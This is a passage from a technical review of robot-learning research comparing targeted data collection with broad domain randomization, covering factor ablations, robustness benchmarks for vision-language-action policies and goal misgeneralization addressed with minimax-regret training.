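A larger starting dataset also favours spreading. When they doubled the initial number of demonstrations for the peg tasks, equal spreading beat the top-pair rule in five of seven comparisons:

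| Peg task | Starting demonstrations | New demonstrations | Top pair | Weighted spreading | Equal spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 300 | 20 | 58.4% | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| Visual | 300 | 100 | 49.3% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Spatial | 480 | 20 | 67.1% | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| Spatial | 480 | 40 | 66.2% | 68.9% | 63.4% |
| Spatial | 480 | 100 | 62.3% | 72.4% | 56.0% |
| Spatial | 480 | 250 | 55.4% | 69.1% | 61.4% |
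| Spatial | 480 | 500 | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% |

Zha and colleagues think the policy had already learned most of what it could from the top pair. A diagnosis becomes less accurate as new data changes the policy, and with 500 new demonstrations, the original curves have to be extrapolated far beyond the data behind them. Collecting a small batch, testing again and then choosing the next batch would avoid this, but each new diagnosis requires more testing. Success in the table often fell as the data grew, which is further evidence of noise.

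### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Drawing scaling curves requires many trained policies. RoboART, a method from *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), needs only one, along with some photographs taken in ordinary conditions. It is designed to predict which changes in the environment would make a robot fail, before anyone sets up those changes for a trial. As with scaling curves, the diagnosis is based on measurement, although people choose which changes to check.

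The robot in their tests grasped objects on a table. It had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with fixed lighting and a pink background. The twelve changes were red, green or blue lighting, a red, green or blue background, four distractor objects, a person standing near the table, and a different table height. RoboART works as follows:

1. An image generator edits photographs of ordinary scenes to show one of the changes. It produces four versions of each photograph, and a second model selects the best or rejects them all.
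2. The policy's network converts each edited photograph into a list of numbers, its internal representation. The software measures how far this lies from the nearest representations of ordinary scenes.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software counts the photograph as an anomaly.
4. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of anomalies.

The policy succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions, so Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that about 35 per cent of ordinary photographs counted as anomalies. If 85 of 100 photographs edited to show blue light exceed that threshold, the predicted success rate under blue light is 15 per cent.

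More than 500 trials on the real robot tested the predictions, with at least 20 for each change under each of two policies. Predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and measured success were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 means the orderings match perfectly. Some results were hard to guess. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent, while a person standing close by made almost no difference.

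Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 19 points as roughly what noise would produce with 20 trials. The standard error of a success rate from 20 trials is at most 11 points, so some of the error probably comes from the predictions. For instance, editing a photograph to add coloured lighting doesn't change the shadows as real lamps would. The method also can't detect changes that don't appear in a photograph, such as a heavier object. However, the ranking matters more than the exact rates for choosing where to collect data.

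For one policy, RoboART predicted the lowest success with a different table height, blue lighting and a blue background. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of demonstrations, roughly 100, in each condition. They then fine-tuned the policy on batches containing 80 per cent old data and 20 per cent new. Success in the three conditions rose to between 2 and 7 times its previous level. These multiples partly reflect low starting points, since a policy that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate.

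The experiment had no baseline with the same amount of untargeted data. A policy fine-tuned on 300 new demonstrations covering all twelve changes (25 each), or three changes picked at random (100 each), might also have improved greatly. The fine-tuned policy did better even in ordinary conditions and in some changed conditions without new data, so part of the gain may have come from further training or from variety in general. The experiment shows that RoboART can find real weaknesses and that data from those conditions helps repair them, but not how much better this is than spreading the same three hours of collection across all twelve changes.

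### Choosing combinations of instructions

More recent tests compare targeted data with the same amount of untargeted data. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied factors in the instruction, such as the colour or position of the object the robot should pick up. These factors are relevant to the task, so the policy had to learn to use them instead of ignoring them. But the practical problem is still how to divide a fixed number of demonstrations.

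Their diagnosis makes two factors compete. For colour and object type, they fine-tuned a model on demonstrations in which each colour always appeared on the same type of object. They then asked for a blue cup when the scene contained only a blue star and a red cup. Reaching for the star meant that the model was following colour, and reaching for the cup meant that it was following object type. If N₁ attempts follow colour and N₂ follow object type, the score is

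(N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂).

The pretrained model π0.5 scored 57.3 per cent, so about 79 in every 100 such attempts followed colour. Across six models, colour was usually the strongest factor, while size and verbs such as "push" had little effect on most of them.

Qi and colleagues used this ranking to decide which demonstrations to collect. Their plan holds the neglected factor at one value while covering every value of the stronger factor, then adds a diagonal band of combinations in which both factors change. They compared it with random combinations and with changing one factor at a time. All three plans had the same number of demonstrations and the same number of changes to the scene. Each task on the real robot had 16 possible instructions, and each policy had 48 trials:

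| Task | Demonstrations | One factor at a time | Random combinations | Guided plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun of a named colour and position | 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Bun of a named colour and position | 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Named sauce on a named part of a pizza | 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Named action with a cup of a named colour | 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

Across all four rows, the guided plan succeeded in 119 of 192 trials, compared with 88 for random combinations and 64 for varying one factor at a time. In the bun task with 100 demonstrations, it also did much better than covering all 16 instructions, which left about six for each.

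The diagonal band may have helped more than the diagnosed choice of factor, however. The robot used the model GR00T-N1.7, whose measured biases for the three pairs of factors in these tasks were only 7 to 10 per cent, close to balanced. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to keep the band but hold the stronger factor constant instead of the neglected one.

In one simulated comparison involving verbs and size, random combinations succeeded 68 per cent of the time and the guided plan 51 per cent. Qi and colleagues suggest that size is hard to judge from images, so extra demonstrations of it help less reliably. The greedy rule has the same problem with the worst-scoring factor.

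Random combinations of factors beat changing one factor at a time in every row of the robot results. In the earlier comparison, however, both the scaling-curve method and its equal-spreading baseline changed one factor per demonstration. Randomly combined factors are closer to broad randomization and might have been a stronger baseline.

### Returning to failed starting positions

A robot can also fail because an object starts in an awkward place, and image editing alone can't supply the right action when the position changes. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that succeeded 86 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent of its failures in one quarter of the starting positions. It failed about 53 per cent of the time in that quarter and less than 1 per cent of the time elsewhere. If an operator supervised 50 episodes spread evenly over all the positions, the policy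 would need correcting in about 7, and the other 43 would mostly repeat what it could already do.

Their method, Mulligan, works in rounds. The policy first attempts the task without help, usually 50 times. The operator then returns to positions where the policy failed, up to a fixed limit, and either corrects it or demonstrates the whole task. The remaining episodes start as far as possible from any position already tried, which helps find new failures. After each round, the researchers retrain the policy on all the data. The method combines targeting with even coverage and updates its diagnosis as the policy changes.

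Ankile and colleagues compared this with choosing starting positions uniformly at random, using the same number of supervised episodes. Mulligan did better across three real tasks and two simulated ones. Evaluators scored the policies for the real tasks over 2,550 test episodes without knowing which method had produced each policy. The researchers combined Mulligan with a value function, which learns from both failures and successes and picks the most promising of several possible actions. Together, the two raised final success on the real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over ordinary learning from corrections. Those gains include the benefit of the value function, so they overstate what the choice of positions contributed.

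## What happens when single factors are added to or removed from broad randomization

Ankile and colleagues could focus an operator's time on a small share of the starting positions because most of their policy's failures came from those positions. Varying only diagnosed factors likewise depends on a few factors accounting for most of what broad randomization achieves. Researchers can check this with an *ablation*, in which they train several policies that differ only in which factors were varied in training, then test them all in the same conditions.

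A factor's measured effect can depend on whether researchers add it to training without variation or remove it from the full set. Suppose a mug robot succeeds 10 per cent of the time without any variation in training, and 50 per cent when training varies both the camera position and the table height. If varying either factor alone is enough to reach 50 per cent, adding one raises success by 40 points, but removing one from the full set changes nothing. A team that tried only removals would conclude that neither factor matters. If the robot needs both, adding one changes nothing, and removing one lowers success by 40 points. Five factors can form 2⁵ = 32 sets, and researchers usually train policies on only a few of them.

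### Removing groups of factors from the block task

In OpenAI's 2018 robot hand work, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained one policy with every randomization, one with none, and three that each left out one group: physics, observation noise, or effects the simulator did not model, including lost motion-capture markers and small random pushes on the block. They tested each policy ten times on the real hand, alternating between policies so that any change in the robot would affect them all.

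| Training | Median successes in a row | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 |
| Without observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Without physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| Without unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomizations | 0 | 1.1 |

Removing either the physics randomization or the unmodelled effects lowered the mean by 15.3, with a standard error of about 5.5. The two losses add up to 30.6, but removing every randomization lowered the mean by only 17.7. A policy trained with varied physics and observation noise, but without the unmodelled effects, averaged only 2.4 more than one trained with no randomization. The benefit of each group therefore depends on the others, as with the camera and table in the second version of the mug example, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the benefit comes from physics.

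Observation noise looked less important. Removing it lowered the mean by 3.7, with a standard error of about 7, so it is unclear from these trials whether the noise helped. But the motion-capture system that located the block was very accurate. When the team later used cameras instead, whose estimates are noisier, removing observation noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5 and the mean from 15.2 to 5.9. With ten trials per policy, the evidence is still thin, but it fits what Andrychowicz and colleagues expected. Dropping observation noise after the first test would probably have hurt performance once the sensors changed.

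The experiment compared whole groups, so it doesn't identify which physical parameters mattered. It also used one trained policy per condition.

Later ablations show a similar mix of large and small effects. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests, success was below 70 per cent after removing variation in soil or obstacle properties and about 80 per cent after removing camera variation. *VIRAL* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot from camera images, found that removing any one of three visual randomizations (surface materials, lighting or camera position) lowered success, and that removing all randomization reduced performance to 65 per cent of the full policy's. The *VIRAL* tests ran in a simulator with every randomization switched on, which favours the policy trained that way.

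### Which changes lower success most

Another kind of experiment keeps the policy fixed and changes the test conditions. An early example is *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023). The researchers built a simulated benchmark with 11 adjustable factors and studied seven of them. They also tested five factors on a real mobile robot that picked up named objects, using an RT-1 policy trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations.

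Policies have changed a great deal since then, so the ordering from 2023 needs checking against newer ones. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models in 10,030 altered versions of simulated tasks, and Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six more recent policies on the same set. The table compares the 2023 robot with three of these models:

| Test condition | Real robot, 2023 | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | π0.5, 2026 | GR00T-N1.7, 2026 |
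|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.7% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| New background | 88.9% | 93.3% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| New lighting | 83.3% | 88.7% | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Distractor objects (in the later tests, also a moved target) | 80.6% | 74.2% | 86.5% | 74.9% |
| New table texture | 52.8% | part of background | part of background | part of background |
| New camera position | 45.8% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
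| New starting pose of the arm | not tested | 31.9% | 75.1% | 38.4% |

Camera position is still among the hardest factors, and background and lighting are still among the easiest. Table texture no longer stands out, although the newer benchmark doesn't score it separately. The arm's starting pose is now one of the largest sources of failure. The researchers left it out of the 2023 ranking, reasoning that operators can usually control it. All these policies were trained on robot data. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the tasks that Guo and colleagues selected from this benchmark, so at least those tasks aren't too hard for every kind of model.

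The ordering partly reflects each policy's training data. Every demonstration for the 2023 robot used the same camera angle, while the backgrounds varied a good deal. In the simulated tests, new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distractors. All the gaps there shrank, from as much as 40 points to less than 10, as the number of training environments rose from 5 to 100.

Fei and colleagues also changed the ranking by fine-tuning a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, backgrounds, lighting, image noise, instructions and distractors. Success with new camera positions rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, almost level with the 94.9 per cent for new lighting. They did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

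A ranking of factors from one policy may therefore not hold for another. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a small model that lost 78.8 points when the camera moved, but only 1.6 with new lighting and 1.1 with a new background. In *RoboHiMan* (2025), however, tasks that chain several skills were particularly sensitive to the colour and texture of objects. The size of the change also matters, because any factor can look minor if the change tested is small enough. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) reports that the average robustness score of two models ranged from 13.6 to 89.0 depending on how far the arm's starting state had moved.

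### When several conditions change at once

If each factor causes its own failures, a team can repair them one at a time. The 2023 study seemed to support this. On the real robot, adding new distractors to a new table texture gave 50.0 per cent success, and adding a new background gave 55.6 per cent, compared with 52.8 for the new texture alone. In simulation, the researchers compared each pair of factors with the harder of the two:

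(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B),

where P_A and P_B are the success rates with one factor changed and P_AB is the rate with both. For 16 of the 21 pairs, the result was between −6 and 6 per cent. On these figures, a second change usually did no further harm.

The real-robot results are also consistent with independent failures. New distractors alone reduced success from 91.7 to 80.6 per cent, and a new table texture alone reduced it to 52.8 per cent. If distractors removed the same proportion of successes with the new texture, the combined rate would be 52.8 × 80.6 / 91.7 = 46.4 per cent. The observed rate was 50.0 per cent, and about 36 trials per figure are too few to distinguish the two.

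Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair of changes, and got quite different results. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57.3 per cent of the time with a new camera position and 85.8 per cent with a new background, but only 37.7 per cent with both. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 51 per cent of the time with both. All 15 pairs did worse than independent failures would predict, and worse than the harder of their two single changes by between 18 and 51 per cent on the measure above. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the simulated policies of 2023 had trained with every factor varied to some extent, whereas the standard LIBERO training demonstrations vary much less.

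*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports even steeper falls. Five policies that succeeded in 69.6 to 99.2 per cent of trials under single changes succeeded in only 9.2 to 12.9 per cent under certain combinations of two or three. These figures need care because the benchmark uses eight test tasks and each of the lower scores is close to one in eight. The combinations may have made seven of the tasks impossible for any policy, while each policy could still do the remaining one.

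How much a minor factor matters depends on how its effect combines with those of other factors. Suppose five minor factors each remove 5 per cent of a policy's successes. If only the largest effect counted, the policy would still lose only 5 per cent with all five present. If the effects are independent, it loses 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With interactions like those Fei and colleagues measured, it loses more.

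### Adding five factors to simulated demonstrations

A factor that causes many failures in tests need not be the most useful one to vary in training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, measured usefulness in training directly. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on simulated demonstrations of five two-armed tasks and ran the policies on a real robot, with no real demonstrations. Every setting used 100 demonstrations per task, so adding a factor did not add data. The success rates on the real robot were:

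| Varied in training | Click bell | Place cup | Hammer block | Stack bowls | Place bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 3.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 31.5% | 7.3% | 12.9% |
| Background | 11.5% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 40.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Camera pose | 23.5% | 17.5% | 4.6% | 42.3% | 16.2% | 20.8% |
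| Table height | 36.9% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 49.6% | 15.4% | 26.6% |
| Height, camera, distractors | 40.0% | 26.3% | 6.5% | 52.7% | 16.5% | 28.4% |
| Height, camera, lighting | 44.2% | 27.9% | 7.3% | 54.6% | 20.0% | 30.8% |
| Height, camera, background | 47.7% | 33.5% | 8.5% | 60.0% | 21.2% | 34.2% |
| All five | 49.7% | 41.0% | 11.5% | 63.1% | 23.8% | 37.8% |

Table height alone provided 19.4 of the 30.6 points gained from all five factors, or nearly two thirds. Table height, camera and background together provided 88 per cent of the gain. Targeted variation needs gains to be concentrated in a few factors, as they are here. A team that can vary only one factor would do much better with table height than with distractors.

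The full set still did best on every task. Adding lighting and distractors, the two weakest factors on their own, to the best set of three gained 3.6 points on average and 7.5 points on the cup-placing task, and required no extra demonstrations.

The gains from varying each factor alone add up to 48 points, but varying the factors together gained only 30.6, so their benefits overlap. Camera pose gained 13.6 points alone, but adding both camera pose and distractors to table height gained only 1.8. Perhaps varying table height and varying camera pose have similar effects on training, since both change where objects appear in the image. Jin and colleagues did not train a policy with only table height and camera pose varied, so their results don't show how much camera pose alone adds to table height.

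The listed real-world tests deliberately varied backgrounds, lighting, objects, distractors and object positions, but not table height or camera pose, the two most useful factors in training. A real camera and table never match the simulated ones exactly, which may be why a policy trained on one fixed geometry failed nearly everywhere. A diagnosis that only compared success rates across the listed test conditions could have missed this mismatch.

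The ranking also depended on how often the simulator varied each factor. For the results in the table, it drew new values once per episode. When Jin and colleagues instead changed the background at every simulation step, average success rose from 15.4 to 21.0 per cent, level with varying camera pose once per episode. Changing camera pose at every step raised its average success to 26.7 per cent, level with table height.

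How much randomization helped also depended on the training method. A related policy succeeded on the real robot an average of 5.6 per cent of the time with imitation alone and 33.4 per cent after reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator. Adding randomization to the reinforcement learning raised this to 42.8 per cent, a gain of 9.4 points, compared with the 30.6 points that randomization added for the imitation policies.

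### Removing position and lighting variation

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AffordSim*, removed factors instead of adding them. Their system generates simulated demonstrations in which the robot grasps each object by the part the task requires. In one real task, putting a banana on a plate, they compared training sets that varied three things: the object's position and orientation, the lighting, and the background, which they reconstructed from photographs of the real workspace. A fifth policy, plain behaviour cloning, never succeeded. The other four had ten trials per setting:

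| Varied in training | Diffusion Policy | ACT | VLA-adapter | π0.5 | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, background, lighting | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Without lighting | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Without background | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Without position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Removing position variation cut π0.5's success rate from 50 to 10 per cent. With only ten trials per setting, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. But all four policies got worse, and together they fell from 12 successes in 40 trials to 2 in 40. That is much harder to explain by chance, so position variation almost certainly helped.

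Lighting added 10 points for π0.5 and nothing for the other three policies. That gain is only one more successful trial, so the experiment is too small to distinguish a useless factor from one that adds several points. Detecting a true rise from 40 to 50 per cent with reasonable confidence would take roughly 400 trials per setting. Small real-robot ablations can identify a dominant factor but can't show that a weak one has no effect.

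Li, Xu and colleagues also varied the range of the object's starting positions in training. In the real tests, the object always started within a 10-centimetre window. Widening the training window from 10 to 20 centimetres raised π0.5's success rate from 30 to 50 per cent, so training on positions outside the test range may have helped. Widening it again to 30 centimetres did not change the success rates of three policies and lowered π0.5's to 40 per cent, one success fewer. They kept the density of demonstrations constant, so the number of demonstrations grew with the window, from 300 to 1,200 and then 2,700. Some of π0.5's gain at 20 centimetres may have come from the extra data.

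### What a ranking of factors can justify

These experiments give good reason to rank factors before putting much effort into any of them. Position mattered far more than lighting for the banana, and table height mattered far more than distractors for the two-armed robot. How much the factors differ in importance varies by task, as the factored scaling curves also showed.

Dropping the minor factors requires stronger evidence. A factor's measured effect may be small because there were too few trials, the test was mild, or another factor already provides the same benefit. It may also be small because of sensors or surroundings that will later change, as with observation noise in the block task and varied backgrounds in *ARSTAG*.

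The more work a factor adds, the more evidence a team should therefore need to keep it. In a simulator, varying the lighting takes almost no human time, so even an uncertain gain of a few points justifies keeping it unless it harms training or ordinary performance. The extra 1,500 demonstrations for a wider banana window are harder to justify, even when software generates them. Recording them at 3 minutes each would take a person 75 hours, and a team would do better to spend some of that time on more trials first.

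## Factors nobody listed and cases sampled too rarely

More trials can show whether a listed factor matters, but they can't reveal a factor that nobody thought to list. Supporters of broad variation argue that it helps with unlisted factors too, because a policy that copes with many kinds of change should cope better with a new one. OpenAI's robot hand still turned the cube with a rubber glove on, though the team didn't measure how often. In imitation learning, *ReShoot* measured a similar effect.

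### Gains in conditions that nobody varied

In this method, a model first captions each recorded demonstration and changes one attribute in the caption, such as an object's colour, the surface material or the background. The software then reduces every recorded frame to an edge map, in effect a line drawing, and a video generator uses the edges and the caption to produce a new scene. The recorded actions stay the same. The captioning model also rewrites the instruction where necessary, so a black bowl may become a red metal one in both the video and the instruction.

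The researchers trained one copy of OpenVLA-OFT on the recorded LIBERO demonstrations and another on an equal mixture of recorded and repainted episodes, with the same number of training steps. On the unaltered tasks, the two succeeded about equally often, 96.9 and 96.5 per cent of the time. On 2,395 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus, the mixture raised success from 82.3 to 85.5 per cent. The effect depended on what the benchmark had altered:

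- With a new camera viewpoint, success rose by 22.5 points.
- With sensor noise, it rose by 12.1 points.
- With a new background texture, it rose by 7 points.
- With new lighting, it did not improve.
- With altered instructions, it fell, more than for any other change.

Results improved most in the tests that moved the camera or added sensor noise, though the software never did either. It often changed words about lighting in the captions, but results in the lighting tests didn't improve at all. Most of the overall gain still came from background texture, which the software did vary. Those tests made up about a third of the total and improved by about 7 points, so they contributed roughly 7/3 = 2.3 of the 3.2 points.

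The researchers attribute the drop in performance on instructions to the rewriting, which moved the training language away from the wording in the tests. Between 26 and 48 per cent of the repainted episodes had new instructions, depending on the group of tasks. Broad variation can therefore have harmful side effects as well as helpful ones.

Training for both policies used the model's standard image augmentation, so the gains were in addition to any that augmentation provided. The researchers did not test whether stronger random colour changes, which take much less compute than generating video, would have worked as well.

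### Targeted data can have the same effect

Majumdar and colleagues fine-tuned their policy on targeted demonstrations under blue light, on a blue background and at a new table height. The policy then also succeeded 2 to 5 times as often in lighting and background conditions for which they had collected no data.

Those other conditions were red and green lighting, and red and green backgrounds. Practice under blue light apparently helped under red light, which is a new value of the same factor. The experiment doesn't show that such practice protects against an entirely different kind of change, and extra training may explain part of the gain.

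Two other experiments provide better evidence that narrow changes can have wide effects. *OXE-AugE* (2025) replaced the robot in the training images with other robots. When tested on the original robot, the resulting policies withstood visual disturbances much better than policies trained only on the original images, and using several replacement robots helped more than using one.

*Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) compared two policies for a two-armed robot that were identical except that one was trained on corrupted images. Training on corrupted images raised average success under two new tabletops, dim light and distractors from 15.3 to 68.0 per cent, but raised success in the original scene by only 5.3 points. All five tasks improved with the new tabletops and in dim light. With distractors, three tasks improved, one stayed the same, and one fell from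 20 successes in 30 trials to 17.

### Why the gains spread

One explanation is that different changes can disrupt the same shortcut. Suppose a policy locates the mug by detecting a pale patch in one part of the image. A new lamp changes the patch's colour, a moved camera shifts its position, and sensor noise breaks it up. Training on mugs of many colours makes the patch an unreliable cue. If the policy learns to use the mug's outline instead, it may work better under all three changes.

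The repainted videos fit this explanation because the generator's only visual input was the outlines. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the repainted frames from the main camera differed from the originals by 81 on average, and the difference was just as large in areas without the edited object. Changing only the bowl's description in a caption could therefore change the look of the whole scene, so these narrow edits were in effect broad randomization.

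The software may also have varied the camera and the noise slightly by accident. Edges in the repainted frames had a correlation with edges in the recorded frames of 0.80 for the main camera and 0.70 for the wrist camera, compared with 0.96 between consecutive recorded frames. Outlines that drift a little may resemble a small camera movement, and flaws in the generated video may resemble sensor noise. *ReShoot* acknowledges the drift but doesn't test whether it contributed to the gains.

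On either explanation, the protection should not extend to factors that training didn't vary, so changing a mug's colour can't prepare a robot for a heavier mug. Even when a policy has trained with a disturbance, its robustness may not carry over to new tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of eight tasks with five kinds of disturbance, then tested it on other tasks with the same disturbances. The policy succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time with altered robot states and 73.2 per cent when the receiving object had moved, but only 20.8 per cent with altered camera calibration. The researchers suggest that a camera change is harder because the policy has to relearn how images correspond to its movements.

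Designers therefore can't tell from a list of the factors varied in training which other factors the policy will handle. They have to test it on some changes that were not used in training.

### When nearly every case fits the wrong goal

Broad randomization can also fail on a listed factor if some of its values are sampled too rarely. In the coin game described at the start, the agent learned to run to the right-hand end because the coin was always there. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere may not be enough to correct this if there are thousands of levels in total. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studied how many such levels are necessary.

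In one of their tasks, a simulated mouse moves through a maze and earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. Reaching the cheese is the intended goal. Reaching the corner is a *proxy goal*, which leads to much the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. Only mazes with the cheese away from the corner distinguish the two goals. Let α be the share of these informative mazes in training.

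Suppose there are 1,000 mazes, and α is 1 per cent. Ignoring the small cost of longer routes, two policies would score as follows:

| | Policy that goes to the cheese | Policy that goes to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in each of 990 mazes with cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 |
| Reward in each of 10 mazes with cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Largest shortfall in any maze | 0 | 1 |

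Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, but in practice training stops somewhat short of the best possible average. If it stops within 0.02 of the best, it could produce either policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of the mazes the mouse meets in deployment, the second policy's average would fall from 0.99 to 0.10.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result for rewards between 0 and 1. If training gets within ε of the best average reward, it can produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal whenever α, the share of informative cases, is at most ε. Such a policy loses nothing in the uninformative cases and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

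### Minimizing the worst regret

The last row of the table suggests another training objective, *minimax regret*. A policy's *regret* in an environment is how far its reward falls short of the best possible there, which is the gap in the theory of Chen and colleagues. The objective is to make the policy's largest regret in any environment as small as possible. The policy that goes to the cheese has a largest regret of 0, and the one that goes to the corner has a largest regret of 1. Any policy within 0.02 of the minimum loses at most 0.02 in any maze, however rare that maze was in training, and therefore at most 0.02 on average over any mixture of mazes it meets later.

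Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced regret as a way to choose training environments. Choosing the environments with the lowest reward would favour impossible ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried that rule, the cheese was out of reach in about 80 per cent of the chosen mazes, and the policies failed even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy could do better, so a regret-based method does not favour it. The method that kept selecting hopelessly weak engines in the simulated moon landing lacked this safeguard.

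The guarantee is weaker when the policy can't observe everything that matters. In the earlier grip example, the robot can't sense x, a mug's deviation from the average, which can be anywhere from −3 to 3. The minimax policy, which has the smallest worst-case regret, uses the average force, and its regret at either extreme is 3² = 9. In a kitchen where every mug has x = 3, it would lose 9 each time, compared with nothing for a policy made for that kitchen.

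### How many informative cases training needs

To test these ideas, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three grid worlds. They found roughly how large a share domain randomization needed before it learned the intended goal:

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
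| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Thousands of informative cases were not enough when they made up only a small share of training. In the corner task, each run drew about 1.5 million mazes. When 1 per cent of them, or roughly 15,000, had the cheese somewhere other than the corner, domain randomization still produced policies that pursued the corner.

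The regret-based methods stored up to 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those. One of them, ACCEL, also added edited copies of the stored mazes. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at a share of 1 per cent. With exact regret values, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three environments at every nonzero share tested. Because of the extra search, training on the two cheese tasks took about 80 minutes per run, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

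Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve every maze, and no one has an equivalent for a real kitchen. The practical alternative was to estimate regret as the best score ever recorded in a maze minus the policy's current average. This estimate failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Suppose a maze has three chests within reach, but no attempt has opened more than one and the policy currently opens one. The estimated regret is zero, so the software treats the maze as mastered, although the true shortfall is about two chests. Researchers are still trying to improve these estimates, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

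The percentage of training examples that must contradict a shortcut depends on the task. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough. In the dish task, the policy's input normally repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave each position once, domain randomization worked fairly well even with small percentages of contrary examples. Training seems to need more of these examples when the shortcut is easier to learn.

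Longer training helped domain randomization a little. In the dish task, it gradually learned the intended goal when 0.1 per cent of mazes were informative. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

### Distractors of the same colour

A similar weakness appeared in the policies of Kabir and colleagues, which learned to put a named block on a mat from scenes where a second robot had placed up to 11 other objects. The best policy succeeded in 66.67 per cent of trials with all 11 distractors present. The researchers then chose distractors that resembled the target:

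| Distractors | Target position | Success with six distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different colour | nearly fixed | 77.78% |
| Same shape, different colour | varied | 72.22% |
| Same colour, different shape | nearly fixed | 20.83% |
| Same colour, different shape | varied | 16.67% |

A policy that picked at random among seven objects of the right colour would choose correctly 14 per cent of the time, so this policy did little better than guessing when there were six distractors of that colour. With one such distractor it succeeded 85.71 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it hadn't ignored shape entirely.

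The training objects partly explain the failure. Each target shared its colour with only one to three of the 11 distractors, so the policy never saw a scene with six distractors of the target's colour. But the same was true of shape, and the average over the eight targets was 2.1 distractors for both. Rarity alone therefore can't explain why the policy confused colours so much less often than shapes. The policy was a fine-tuned version of π0.5, which Qi and colleagues had found to follow colour far more often than object type. Like the mouse with six copies of the dish's position, it probably needed more contrary examples because it started with a strong preference.

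### What diagnosis can and can't change

Diagnosis helps by making informative cases more common. If training draws them k times as often as before, their share rises from α to

kα / (1 − α + kα).

With α at 1 per cent and k at 50, the share becomes 34 per cent. Majumdar and colleagues made a smaller adjustment of this kind by filling 20 per cent of every training batch with their 300 or so new demonstrations, which were about 9 per cent of all the data. DFA also varies the factor that caused the failure. If that factor was the mug's colour, DFA's copies pair the same movement with every colour on the list, so colour no longer helps predict the movement.

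A regret-based method diagnoses problems by measuring where the policy falls short of what is possible, so nobody has to name the proxy goal in advance. But the reward must be correct in the rare cases. If the designers had carelessly rewarded reaching the corner, high regret would have led training towards the wrong goal. A person can catch that mistake by stating what the robot was meant to do.

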